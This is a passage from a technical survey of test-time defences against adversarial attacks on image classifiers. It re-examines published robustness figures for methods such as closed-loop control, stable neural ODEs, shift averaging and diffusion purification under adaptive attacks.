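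Their defence tries to block this shift by switching off neurons that belong to other classes. It needs a ranking of the neurons for each class, which they obtain in one of two ways. One is to switch off each neuron in turn and measure how far the class's score falls on images of that class. The other uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare the images that activate a neuron with the name of the class. At inference, the defence runs the network twice:

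1. Add a little random noise to the image and run the network to get a provisional class.
2. Run the network again on the image without noise, keeping only the neurons ranked highest for that class. On CIFAR-10, this means 50 of the 512 neurons in the chosen layer of a ResNet-18.

Each class has a fixed mask, but the image determines which mask the network uses. If the provisional class is wrong, the mask favours the wrong answer. Kulkarni and Weng recognised this weakness and tested for it. Besides AutoAttack, they ran eight other attacks, six of which transferred perturbations from the underlying network, and counted an image as broken if any of the nine succeeded. These are the average gains over the underlying networks, using the first kind of ranking:

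| Dataset | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under all nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.9 points | 1.8 points |
| ImageNet | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |

So between 40% and 70% of the apparent gain disappeared under a broader set of attacks. An experiment with one WideResNet-34-10 suggests that the rest may be fragile too. Without the defence, its robust accuracy under all nine attacks was 56.12%. With masks but no noise in the first run, it scored 58.59% under AutoAttack but the same 56.12% under all nine attacks, so the masks alone gave no real protection. Adding the noise raised accuracy under all nine to 57.88%. Randomly chosen masks gave no gain with or without noise, which shows that the ranking matters.

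Noise alone provides almost no robustness. When Kulkarni and Weng used noise without masks, the same network scored 56.14%. An attacker can therefore fool a noisy run about as often as a normal one, and fooling the first run is usually enough to select the wrong mask. The natural attack on this defence would target only the noisy first run, then use the resulting perturbations against the whole system. The nine attacks don't include this one, because the transferred perturbations came from the network without noise.

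Attacking the full system is a poor substitute for attacking the first run. Kulkarni and Weng point out that gradients can flow through both runs, since the method weights the masks by the provisional class probabilities. But the method divides the scores by 0.01 before computing these probabilities, so a lead of 0.5 becomes 50. The leading class then has a probability so close to 1 that almost no gradient reaches the first run. The remaining 1.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 may be real, but an attack on the first run could well reduce it.

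### Modules trained with the network

Some methods add an operation on the activations before adversarial training and train it with the rest of the network. Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS, 2021) estimates which channels matter for each image and turns down the others. CIFS (2021) also selects channels by their estimated importance. Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR, 2023) splits the activations into robust and non-robust parts, then passes the non-robust part through a small extra network to recover any useful information it contains.

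Activation Amplification and Attenuation, A3, which Gonçalves and colleagues introduced in 2026, rescales activations with far fewer extra weights than FSR. In a ResNet-18, it comes after the last block of layers and works as follows:

1. Average each channel over the image and multiply the result by a learned matrix. This produces a mask that marks each channel as selected or not.
2. Add up the absolute activations in all channels to get s₁, and those in the selected channels to get s₂.
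3. Compute f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁), which lies between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the selected channels by 1 − f and the other channels by f.

If the activations add up to 1,000 and the selected channels account for 100 of that, f is about 0.67. The selected channels shrink to about a third of their size and the others to two thirds.

During training, A3 also enlarges the channels by factors of 1 + f and 2 − f to produce amplified activations, which serve as a negative example. A ranking loss penalises the network whenever its cross-entropy on attacked images is higher with shrunken activations than with amplified ones. Another loss keeps the scores for clean and attacked images similar to each other and different from the scores from amplified activations. At inference, the network uses only the shrunken activations.

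Gonçalves and colleagues trained all four modules with standard PGD adversarial training on a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they measured:

| Module | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| FSR | 51.45% | 45.92% |
| A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% |

CAS and CIFS appear to help under PGD but reduce robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Both scored lower under AutoAttack than the network without a module in all 18 combinations of two network designs, three datasets and three methods of adversarial training. FSR scored higher in 14 of the 18, usually by less than a point, and A3 scored higher in all of them, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. One group produced these results by re-running its competitors' methods, though it used the original code and recommended settings.

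A3 raises the ResNet-18's accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack. Running PGD for longer doesn't close the gap, since accuracy is still 57.0% after 100 steps. That is nearly ten points higher than under AutoAttack, compared with a difference of about three points for the network without A3. PGD must be failing on the A3 network for some reason other than too few steps.

Gonçalves and colleagues also ran the trained network with the A3 module switched off, which separates what happens in training from what happens at inference:

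| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off at inference | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on at inference | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Training with A3 adds 2.4 points under both PGD and AutoAttack, as a real improvement should. Turning the module on at inference adds another 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, so the rescaling mainly makes PGD less effective. Although A3 changes activations, it works largely as a training-time method, because about four fifths of its AutoAttack gain comes from better weights.

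One plausible explanation is that the module gives PGD an easier way to raise its loss than changing the prediction. PGD here maximizes the cross-entropy loss, which also increases when the network becomes less confident in the right answer. Since f depends on the image, a perturbation can change how much the activations shrink, and smaller activations generally mean lower confidence. PGD can then use part of its perturbation budget to make a correct prediction less certain without making it wrong. One of the attacks in AutoAttack avoids this problem by using a loss that doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores.

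The confidence figures fit this explanation. Among images that the network still classified correctly after 100 steps of PGD, average confidence was 80.7% without A3 and 60.9% with it. Under an attack that compares class scores instead of maximising cross-entropy, the gain was 4.1 points, much closer to the 3.0 points under AutoAttack. Replacing the logarithms in f with a simple ratio, s₂/s₁, lowered robust accuracy by 6.7 points under PGD, the weaker attack, but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack.

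Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Robust accuracy fell with more attack steps and with larger budgets, and Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks. These checks rule out the crudest kinds of masking, but none uses an attack designed for A3. Such an attack could hold f constant in the backward pass, so that PGD gains nothing by changing the network's confidence, and use a smoother version of the nearly on-or-off mask. If the mask's random noise stays on at inference, the attack would also need to average over several draws. The 0.6-point gain from rescaling might disappear under such an attack. The 2.4-point gain from training is more reliable because, with the module off, the network is an ordinary ResNet-18 and poses no unusual difficulty for AutoAttack.

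## Can a network correct its activations separately for each input?

A network can correct its activations separately for each input, but this has added at most a few points of robust accuracy to adversarially trained networks. Researchers have tried two main approaches. The first iteratively moves the activations towards values typical of clean images during inference. Two well-known defences of this kind did badly when other researchers attacked them properly. The second approach averages the activations from several shifted copies of the image. It has held up better, gaining about two points in the most thorough test.

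### Closed-loop control

Engineers call a controller closed-loop when it measures the state of a system and adjusts its response, as a thermostat does. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, applied this idea to the layers of a trained network. An ordinary network computes each layer's activations xₜ₊₁ from the previous layer's xₜ. Theirs first adds an offset uₜ:

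xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ + uₜ)

The weights stay fixed, and the network works out new offsets for every image.

Choosing the offsets requires a model of what normal activations look like. The activations of clean images mostly lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 clean training images to learn such a surface at each of five points in a ResNet-20. One version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most and gives a flat surface. Another uses small autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their input and can learn a curved surface. The reconstruction error is the distance between an activation vector and its reconstruction on the surface.

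Suppose two activations are always equal on clean images, so the surface is the line where they match. If an attack produces 3 and 1, the nearest point on the line is (2, 2), and adding offsets of −1 and +1 reduces the reconstruction error to zero.

In a real network, an offset at one layer changes all the later activations, so the method optimizes the offsets together:

1. Set all offsets to zero and run the network.
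2. Add up the squared reconstruction errors at all the layers, plus a small penalty on the size of the offsets.
3. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to each offset, and change the offsets to lower it.
4. Repeat between 5 and 50 times, then use the last offsets for the prediction.

None of these steps needs the correct label. Optimizing the offsets together seems to matter, because correcting each layer separately gave only 4% robust accuracy in a test where the full method gave 50%.

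Chen and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear network whose layers preserve lengths. They split the perturbation into a part z∥ along the surface and a part z⊥ at right angles to it. After t layers, the remaining error is

‖error‖² = α²ᵗ‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖²

where α = c/(1 + c) and c is the weight of the penalty on the offsets. With c = 0.1, α is about 0.09. If the perturbation has length 3 at right angles to the surface and length 1 along it, two layers reduce the first part to 0.025 but leave the second at 1. The method therefore relies on adversarial perturbations lying mostly off the surface. That may be true of attacks on an undefended network, but an attacker who knows about the surface can aim along it.

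These are the published results for the PCA version on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD:

| Budget | Ordinary network | With control | PGD-trained network | With control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92% | 88% | 83% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 50% | 74% | 73% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 31% | 63% | 65% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 11% | 40% | 46% |

Under another attack, which compares class scores instead of using cross-entropy, robust accuracy did not fall as the budget grew, which is one of the warning signs listed earlier. The ordinary network with control scored 75% at 2/255, 75% at 4/255 and 76% at 8/255.

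### Why the adaptive attack was feasible after all

Chen and colleagues argued that an effective attack on their defence would be very hard to find, because the attacked image would have to produce zero reconstruction error at every layer, leaving the defence nothing to correct. Ordinary gradient attacks can't guarantee this, and Chen and colleagues thought that searching for such an image layer by layer would be "extremely costly".

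They did try one attack designed for defences based on surfaces of this kind. It searches for adversarial images that lie on the surface at the input, where the defence can't detect them. Control still raised accuracy from 1% to 78%, because the perturbation moved off the surface in later layers. But the attack accounted only for the surface at the input, not for the surfaces at the hidden layers or for the optimization.

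The argument about zero reconstruction error is flawed because an attack can succeed without reaching zero error. Zero error everywhere would make the offsets zero, so the defence would do nothing, but an attacker only needs the final answer to be wrong. Even large offsets can fail to bring the activations back across the decision boundary, especially if much of the perturbation lies along the surface.

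Croce and colleagues made this point in 2022 and also showed that the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through the optimization. Their attack, a form of BPDA, waits until the defence has computed its offsets, treats them as constants, and computes the gradient of the last run through the network. This gradient is only approximate, because a different image would lead to different offsets, but it was accurate enough for the attack to work.

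The original weights were not public, so Croce and colleagues trained their own ResNet-20 and looked for settings that came close to the published results. With control, it classified 89.1% of clean images correctly. They then attacked it at 2/255, the budget at which the defence had looked strongest:

| Attack | Robust accuracy with control |
|---|---|
| 20-step PGD on the undefended network, then transferred | 34.5% |
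| 20-step PGD with BPDA | 9.5% |
| 100-step Auto-PGD with BPDA | 5.6% |

The undefended network scored 0%, so the defence may do a little good, but the adaptive attack removed most of the apparent gain. (Their summary table gives 34.5% as the published figure. It is actually their own reproduction of a published 50%.)

They did not test control on an adversarially trained network. The published gain from 40% to 46% at 8/255 therefore has not been refuted, but it was measured only with attacks that ignored the defence. Such attacks overstated robustness about sixfold on the ordinary network.

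### The stable neural ODE

A different way to correct activations is to add a layer that pulls them towards stable values. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, put such a layer between a network's feature extractor and its final layer. It starts with the extracted features z(0) and lets them change for a fixed time T according to a differential equation:

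dz/dt = f(z)

An equilibrium is a point where f(z) = 0, so z stops changing. It is stable if nearby points move towards it. For example, the equation dz/dt = −(z − 2) has a stable equilibrium at 2. If an attack makes a feature start at 2.3, its distance from the equilibrium shrinks from 0.3 to 0.3e⁻ᵀ after time T, which is about 0.002 when T = 5.

With many features, stability depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of the rates at which each component of f changes with each feature. An equilibrium is stable if all the eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts. Computing eigenvalues throughout training would be slow, so Kang and colleagues use a simpler condition that guarantees stability. Each diagonal entry must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. They add penalties to the training loss that encourage this,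 and another that keeps f(z(0)) small so that the features of clean images start near an equilibrium. They also fix the weights of the final layer so that the directions for different classes are as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine similarity between any two directions is −1/9.

Stability helps only if the attacked features are still near an equilibrium of the correct class. The feature extractor may turn the attacker's small change to the image into a large change in the features. If the features end up near an equilibrium of another class, the layer pulls them towards the wrong class.

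Kang and colleagues tested the layer on a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES. AutoAttack at 8/255 gave these results:

| Attack | TRADES network alone | With stable neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48% | 85.18% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| Auto-PGD, difference of logits ratio | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| All four | 53.69% | 57.76% |

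The results of the individual attacks suggest gradient masking. FAB found almost no adversarial examples once the layer was in place. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks on the original network but the strongest on the defended one. The layer is meant to stop attacks by shrinking small changes in the features, but this also shrinks the gradients that pass back through it, so gradient-based attacks can miss adversarial examples that still exist.

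Other experiments in the paper show the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, a network without adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 4% at T = 6, 31% at T = 7 and 79% at T = 8, under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, another network without adversarial training scored 55.6% under a direct PGD attack but only 34% when the adversarial examples came from an ordinary ResNet-18. Kang and colleagues named gradient masking as a possible reason for this.

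A transfer attack by Croce and colleagues cut the defended network's robust accuracy to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the TRADES network alone. For ℓ2 perturbations, the transfer attack cut robust accuracy from the published 67.75% to 58.2%, below the 59.1% of the network alone.

The result was clearer for a larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, which had a published robust accuracy of 71.28% with the stable neural ODE. The transfer attack lowered this to 65.02%. Accuracy fell further, to the 64.20% that RobustBench lists, when an image counted as broken if either that attack or AutoAttack succeeded. The network scored 66.56% without the ODE layer, so the defence seems to have lowered its robust accuracy by more than two points.

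### Averaging over shifted images

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, by Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), avoids optimization altogether. Stochastic resonance is an effect known from physics and signal processing, in which added noise makes a weak signal easier to detect. Here the "noise" is a set of small shifts of the image:

1. Make a copy of the image for every combination of up to d whole pixels horizontally and vertically, filling the empty edges with zeros. This gives N = (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 when d = 3.
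2. Run each copy through the network up to a chosen layer.
3. Shift each set of features back by the same amount, so that they line up with the original image.
4. Average the features and run the rest of the network once.

In a vision transformer, each feature vector describes a patch of many pixels, so a shift of one pixel is smaller than the spacing between features. The method therefore enlarges the feature map to the size of the image before shifting it back, and shrinks it again after averaging.

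The features of a real object should move with the object and remain after averaging. The effect of an adversarial perturbation depends more on exactly how its pixels line up with the network's filters and patches, so it may differ between copies and partly cancel out in the average.

### How much does averaging reduce the error?

Let vᵢ be the error that the attack causes in the features of copy i, after they have been shifted back. For small perturbations, the mean squared size of the averaged error is

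(1/N²) × [ Σ mean‖vᵢ‖² + Σ mean(vᵢ · vⱼ) ]

where the first sum covers all the copies and the second covers all pairs of different copies. Suppose that every error has a typical (root-mean-square) size σ. If the errors are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero and the first is Nσ². The result is σ²/N, so the typical size of the averaged error is σ/√N. With 49 copies, averaging would reduce the error to a seventh.

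If the average correlation between two errors is ρ instead, the second sum is N(N − 1)ρσ², and the typical size becomes

σ × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

Lao and colleagues measured these correlations in a vision transformer on ImageNet, using a PGD attack that took all the shifts into account. The average correlation was 0.09 at the first layer, 0.25 at the second transformer block, and between 0.31 and 0.41 from the third block onwards. They describe these values as far from perfect alignment and say they support the assumption that the errors are uncorrelated.

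That reading is too generous, because the second sum has many more terms than the first. With 49 copies and a correlation of 0.25, it is 48 × 0.25 = 12 times as large as the first, whereas the 1/√N result requires it to be much smaller. The formula gives √(13/49), or about 0.51, so averaging only halves the error:

| Copies | Error left if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.25 | If ρ = 0.36 (last block) |
|---|---|---|---|
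| 9 (d = 1) | 33% | 58% | 66% |
| 25 (d = 2) | 20% | 53% | 62% |
| 49 (d = 3) | 14% | 51% | 61% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 60% |

For any fixed correlation ρ above zero, the error can't fall below √ρ times its original size, however many copies the defender uses. Most of the reduction comes from the first nine copies.

These estimates are rough because they assume errors of equal size, and the CIFAR-10 networks may have different correlations. In a separate test on DINO, another image encoder, using 49 copies reduced the distance between the features of clean and attacked images from 12.30 to 2.64. That is a reduction to about a fifth, which is better than the table's estimate for correlated errors, but not to a seventh. Lao and colleagues don't say whether that attack took the averaging into account. If it didn't, the correlations should be lower, because the attacker had no reason to find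 a perturbation that works on all the copies at once.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

Lao and colleagues added the method to several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks without changing the weights. For a ResNet-18, they ran most of the attacks twice. The adaptive version could use the gradients through every shifted copy. These are the results at 8/255:

| Attack | ResNet-18 alone | With averaging, non-adaptive | With averaging, adaptive |
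|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.02% | 84.93% | 84.93% |
| FGSM | 56.21% | 61.02% | 58.81% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.22% | 56.08% | 53.58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37% | 55.17% | 52.39% |
| Worst case over the non-AutoAttack tests | 45.90% | 53.68% | 50.95% |
| AutoAttack | 44.11% | 49.78% | not reported |

Under 100-step PGD, the defence gains 8.8 points against an attacker who ignores it and 6.0 against one who knows about it. Unlike the optimization-based defences, it therefore keeps most of its gain under an adaptive attack. Filling the edges with something other than zeros makes little difference, as five alternatives gave between 54.3% and 55.2% under 100-step PGD.

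Non-adaptive AutoAttack was stronger than all the adaptive attacks combined, leaving 49.78% of images correctly classified compared with 50.95%. The defended network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 49.78%, and an adaptive version of AutoAttack would presumably lower it further. If adaptation lowered it by 2.7 points, the same drop it caused in worst-case accuracy over the other attacks, the gain over the network alone would be about three points instead of 5.7.

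Lao and colleagues suggest that the defender benefits from how much memory an adaptive attack requires. For one ImageNet-sized image, the memory needed rose from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes. An attacker can instead process the copies one at a time and add up their gradients, which takes longer but needs little extra memory.

### Is the TRADES baseline right?

The largest AutoAttack gain in the paper is for a WideResNet-34 trained with TRADES. The paper lists its robust accuracy as 46.81% without averaging and 54.02% with it, a gain of 7.2 points, but the 46.81% figure looks too low.

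The 53.9% that Croce and colleagues measured for a TRADES network doesn't settle this, because that network, which Kang and colleagues had used, has different weights from the one Lao and colleagues used. Its clean accuracy is 85.48%, while theirs has 84.92%. That is exactly the clean accuracy of the original TRADES network, and Lao and colleagues say they used publicly released weights, so their network is very likely the original one.

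Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the original and measured 53.08% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues did the same in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) and measured 53.11% at 8/255. If the weights are the same, averaging improved robust accuracy by only about 0.9 points, even against a non-adaptive attack.

The paper's other results for this network also suggest an error in the baseline. The gain was 2.7 points under 100-step PGD and 2.9 in the worst case over the attacks other than AutoAttack, so a gain of 7.2 under AutoAttack would be surprising. A network trained with MART gained 6.5 points, from 44.27% to 50.72%, but again only under non-adaptive AutoAttack.

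### A stronger test of averaging

Pérez and colleagues provide a close substitute for the missing adaptive AutoAttack result. They average a network's class scores over the original image and a few copies altered by mirroring and cropping. Cropping here means adding a four-pixel border and cutting out a region of the original size, which shifts the image by a few pixels.

On CIFAR-10, averaging features and averaging scores should give almost the same result. Lao and colleagues average after the last convolutional block, after which a standard ResNet-18 only averages each channel over the image and applies a linear layer. Averaging over the copies before or after these two operations gives the same output. Shifting the features back also hardly affects a channel's average, except at the edges. The main remaining differences are the number of shifts and the use of mirror images.

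Pérez and colleagues chose alterations that would not interfere with attacks. The crops stay the same for every image, so nothing is random, and gradients pass through all the copies. They could therefore run AutoAttack on the complete defended model, which makes the attack adaptive. These are some of their results at 8/255:

| CIFAR-10 network | Alone | With averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.11% | 55.49% | 2.4 points |
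| MART, different network from Lao's | 56.75% | 58.94% | 2.2 points |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.53% | 61.99% | 1.5 points |
| Strongest network tested | 63.29% | 64.55% | 1.3 points |

The average gain in robust accuracy was 2.0 points across seven CIFAR-10 networks and 1.3 points across three CIFAR-100 networks. Clean accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet, with a large perturbation budget of 16/255, averaging raised one network's robust accuracy from 4.2% to 6.4%.

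Results for the individual attacks show no sign of gradient masking. On the TRADES network, averaging raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.4 points under each of the three gradient-based attacks, and Square Attack remained the weakest of the four. But with the stable neural ODE, the gains ranged from 3 to 29 points depending on the attack.

The reported gains may be slightly overstated, because Pérez and colleagues tried several combinations of mirror images and crops and reported the best one for each network. But all ten CIFAR networks improved under an attack on the full defence, so a gain of one to three points is much more believable than the larger gains reported for stochastic resonance.

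Shifting features back matters more when the network makes a prediction for every pixel. For optical flow, which estimates how each part of a scene moves between two video frames, Lao and colleagues compared averaging the features with averaging the final predictions. Averaging the features gave smaller errors under attack for every number of shifts they tried. It also requires less computation, because the later part of the network runs only once.

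### Recent defences for CLIP

Several inference-time defences from 2025 and 2026 protect CLIP, the image-and-text model, usually without adversarial training. Lao and colleagues combined their averaging with two of them, TTC (test-time counterattacks, 2025) and CSR (contrastive spectral rectification, 2026). Both change the image before the averaging is applied to its features. On ImageNet at 1/255, adding the averaging raised robust accuracy from 38.5% to 48.1% with TTC and from 18.8% to 31.1% with CSR.

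Lao and colleagues measured these gains against a ten-step PGD attack and report no adaptive attack on either combination. An adaptive attack would have to account for both the change to the image and the averaging, and ten steps would be few even against an ordinary network. Until someone runs an adaptive attack, the figures are better evidence that the methods work together against a weak attacker than that they make CLIP robust.

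## How do methods that clean or randomise the input compare?

Cleaning an image before classifying it has given much less robustness than the first evaluations suggested. The best-known method is diffusion purification, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 71% to about 46% under stronger attacks, far below that of the best adversarially trained networks. Diffusion purification does seem to do better than those networks against kinds of perturbation they weren't trained on. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. This method has a proof of robustness, but only against small perturbations.

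### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, cleaned images with a diffusion model, the same kind of step-by-step denoiser that generates extra pictures for adversarial training. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add Gaussian noise, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising process from that noise level back to a clean picture.
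3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs the forward diffusion process a tenth of the way to pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, this gives an α of about 0.90 and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An attack at 8/255 changes each value by at most about 0.06 on that scale.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise can only bring the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. But too much noise hides the object, and the model may then generate a different one, so the noise level has to balance these two effects.

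A good deal of the attack can survive the first step, even though the noise is five times larger than the perturbation, because random noise mostly cancels across pixels while an attack's changes add up. If an attack changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, the total shift is about ten standard deviations of the noise in that direction. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, make a similar objection that clean and attacked images often remain noticeably different after the noise is added, and that DiffPure's diffusion model was never trained to correct that difference.

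### From 71% to 46%

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10, about five points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported up to 44.4%. The classifiers were not adversarially trained, so almost all of this robustness must have come from the purifier.

To compute a gradient through dozens of denoising steps without running out of memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation instead of storing every step. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes that this gradient is exact in theory but depends in practice on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the adjoint method and the use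 of AutoAttack, and attacked DiffPure with gradients from a simplified version of the denoising process.

Li and colleagues then computed the full gradient, recomputing intermediate results to save memory. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged 20 random draws at each step (EoT). They compare these results for DiffPure:

| How the attack gets its gradient | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|
| BPDA, treating the purifier as the identity | 81.40% |
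| Adjoint method, Nie and colleagues | 71.29% |
| Stand-in process, *Robust Evaluation* | 51.13% |
| Full gradient, Li and colleagues | 45.83% |

Doubling the number of steps or draws made no real difference, so this particular attack had probably reached its limit. The test used only 512 images, so the sampling error was about four points either way. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also used exact gradients and got 55.96% for DiffPure and 40.97% for GDMP, a version that guides the denoising to stay close to the input. The published figure for GDMP was 90.10%.

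BPDA did so badly because the identity is a poor substitute for this purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression leave clean images almost unchanged, so BPDA works well against those purifiers, but diffusion models alter the images' structure considerably. It also found that purification seldom restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbation into some other consistent change.

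In the original paper, Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one using the same diffusion model, and robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness made the defence stronger, but it could equally have made their attack weaker, and later results favour that explanation. Li and colleagues measured 45.83% with random denoising and 41.21% with a deterministic method, a gap of about five points rather than 31, although the set-ups were not identical.

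### Newer attacks on diffusion purifiers

Most evaluations purify each attacked image once and check the answer. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that this is too generous to the defence, because an attacker can often resubmit the same image, which is then purified with new random noise. If the defence classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, ten attempts give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. They conclude that diffusion purification "collapses" when evaluations account for repeated attempts.

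Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection in *DiffHammer* and add that averaging gradients over random purifications of an image, as EoT does, may give a direction of little use against any of them, because different purifications can have different weak points. DiffHammer instead concentrates its attack on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

Kassis and colleagues also dispute the idea that a diffusion model pulls attacked images back towards natural ones. They argue that a gradient attack on the whole system effectively targets the diffusion model and makes it generate adversarial images. One of their attacks uses smooth, low-frequency changes that a denoiser is unlikely to remove. *TARO* (2026) tested this attack on CIFAR-10 against a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and reported 0.0% robust accuracy. The attack limits how different the image looks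 rather than how much each pixel changes, so the 0.0% doesn't replace the 46% measured with a per-pixel limit of 8/255. *TARO* reports that its own purifier held up substantially better under the same attack.

Some evaluations still use attacks that can overestimate robustness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), another diffusion purifier, cites several studies in which AutoAttack did so for such defences and one in which PGD with EoT was a better test. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to keep its results comparable with those of adversarial training. Figures obtained this way are best read as loose upper bounds on robustness.

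### Purification and unfamiliar attacks

A purifier doesn't have to be trained for a particular norm, which should help against attacks that adversarial training didn't cover. Li and colleagues tested this with large WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They also tested their own purifier, ADBM, a diffusion model fine-tuned to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones.

| Defence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
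|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞, 50 million generated images | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

(DiffPure scores less here than in the earlier table because Li and colleagues used a faster denoising process with five steps.)

Adversarial training is 23 points ahead of ADBM on the norm used in training and far behind on the other two. However, it was tested with AutoAttack, which is reliable against an ordinary network, while the purifiers were tested using PGD with EoT and one purification per image. The purifiers' figures could therefore still fall, but the ℓ1 gap is about 40 points and would probably not disappear entirely. A fairer comparison would include a network adversarially trained on several norms.

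The purifiers also did well against black-box attacks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. ADBM averaged 93% accuracy over four attacks, compared with 81% for the best adversarially trained network. The gap may be partly due to the choice of attacks, since three of them search by repeatedly querying the defence, and random purification can change the answer to the same query.

### Anti-adversaries

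Other purifiers adjust each input by gradient descent until some loss is low, then classify it. They have no model of what a clean image looks like. Croce and colleagues re-evaluated several of these purifiers in 2022.

The anti-adversary defence takes two gradient steps that change the image to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts, then classifies the changed image. This is meant to undo an attack, which lowers confidence in the correct class.

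Croce and colleagues point out that this can't help. Let c(x) be the class that the network predicts for an image x, and x′ the image after the two steps. Raising the network's confidence in c(x) doesn't change the winner, so c(x′) = c(x). This holds for every image, including attacked ones. The defended network therefore has the same decision boundary as the underlying network, and exactly the same adversarial examples. (Large steps occasionally change a prediction through numerical error, but the effect disappears with smaller ones.)

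Any measured gain must then come from a weaker attack. When a network is very confident, PGD has little gradient to follow, and Square Attack is also less effective because it relies on changes in the scores. This defence is the input-cleaning one mentioned earlier. Its published robust accuracy of 79.2% fell to 66.6% under RayS, the same as for the underlying network. Adversarial examples transferred from the underlying network were more effective, reducing accuracy to 63.7% with or without the defence.

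### Self-supervised and score-based purification

Self-supervised purification uses a task that needs no labels. In the version that Croce and colleagues tested, the network processes two altered copies of the image, and the loss is the distance between its two outputs. Training makes these outputs consistent for clean images. At inference, the defence changes the input to reduce the loss. It tries eleven limits on the size of the change and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

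An attacker can look for an image that the network misclassifies consistently in both altered copies, which leaves the defence little to correct. The published robust accuracy of 51.02% was measured on FGSM examples made for the underlying network. FGSM often beat PGD in the original tests, a sign that those tests may have been unreliable. When Croce and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD with BPDA, averaging the gradients at the intermediate images, accuracy fell to 3.7%.

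Score-based purification is a forerunner of DiffPure. The score is the direction in which an image becomes more probable under a model of natural images. The defence adds noise to the input, takes ten steps along the estimated score, and repeats this ten times with fresh noise. It then averages the resulting class probabilities.

Its developers reported 69.71% robust accuracy under an attack that used BPDA with the identity. Croce and colleagues noticed that the approximation was unnecessary, since every step of the defence is differentiable. With true gradients averaged over 200 random draws, robust accuracy was 33.7%. The underlying network scored 0%, so purification may have provided some real robustness. But the attack ran for only ten steps, and a longer one might have found more adversarial examples.

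### TETRA and low-entropy rectification

TETRA, from Blau, Ganz and colleagues, in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, replaces the usual prediction with a measurement of distance. It relies on a property of adversarially trained networks described earlier, that following their gradients tends to produce visible features of the target class. For each class k, TETRA looks for a change δ that minimises

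L(f(x + δ), k) + (γ/2) · ‖δ‖²

The first term makes the image look like class k to the network, and the second keeps the change small. TETRA then predicts the class that needed the smallest δ. If an attack has made the network classify a cat as a horse, the image should still need a smaller change to become a convincing cat than a convincing horse.

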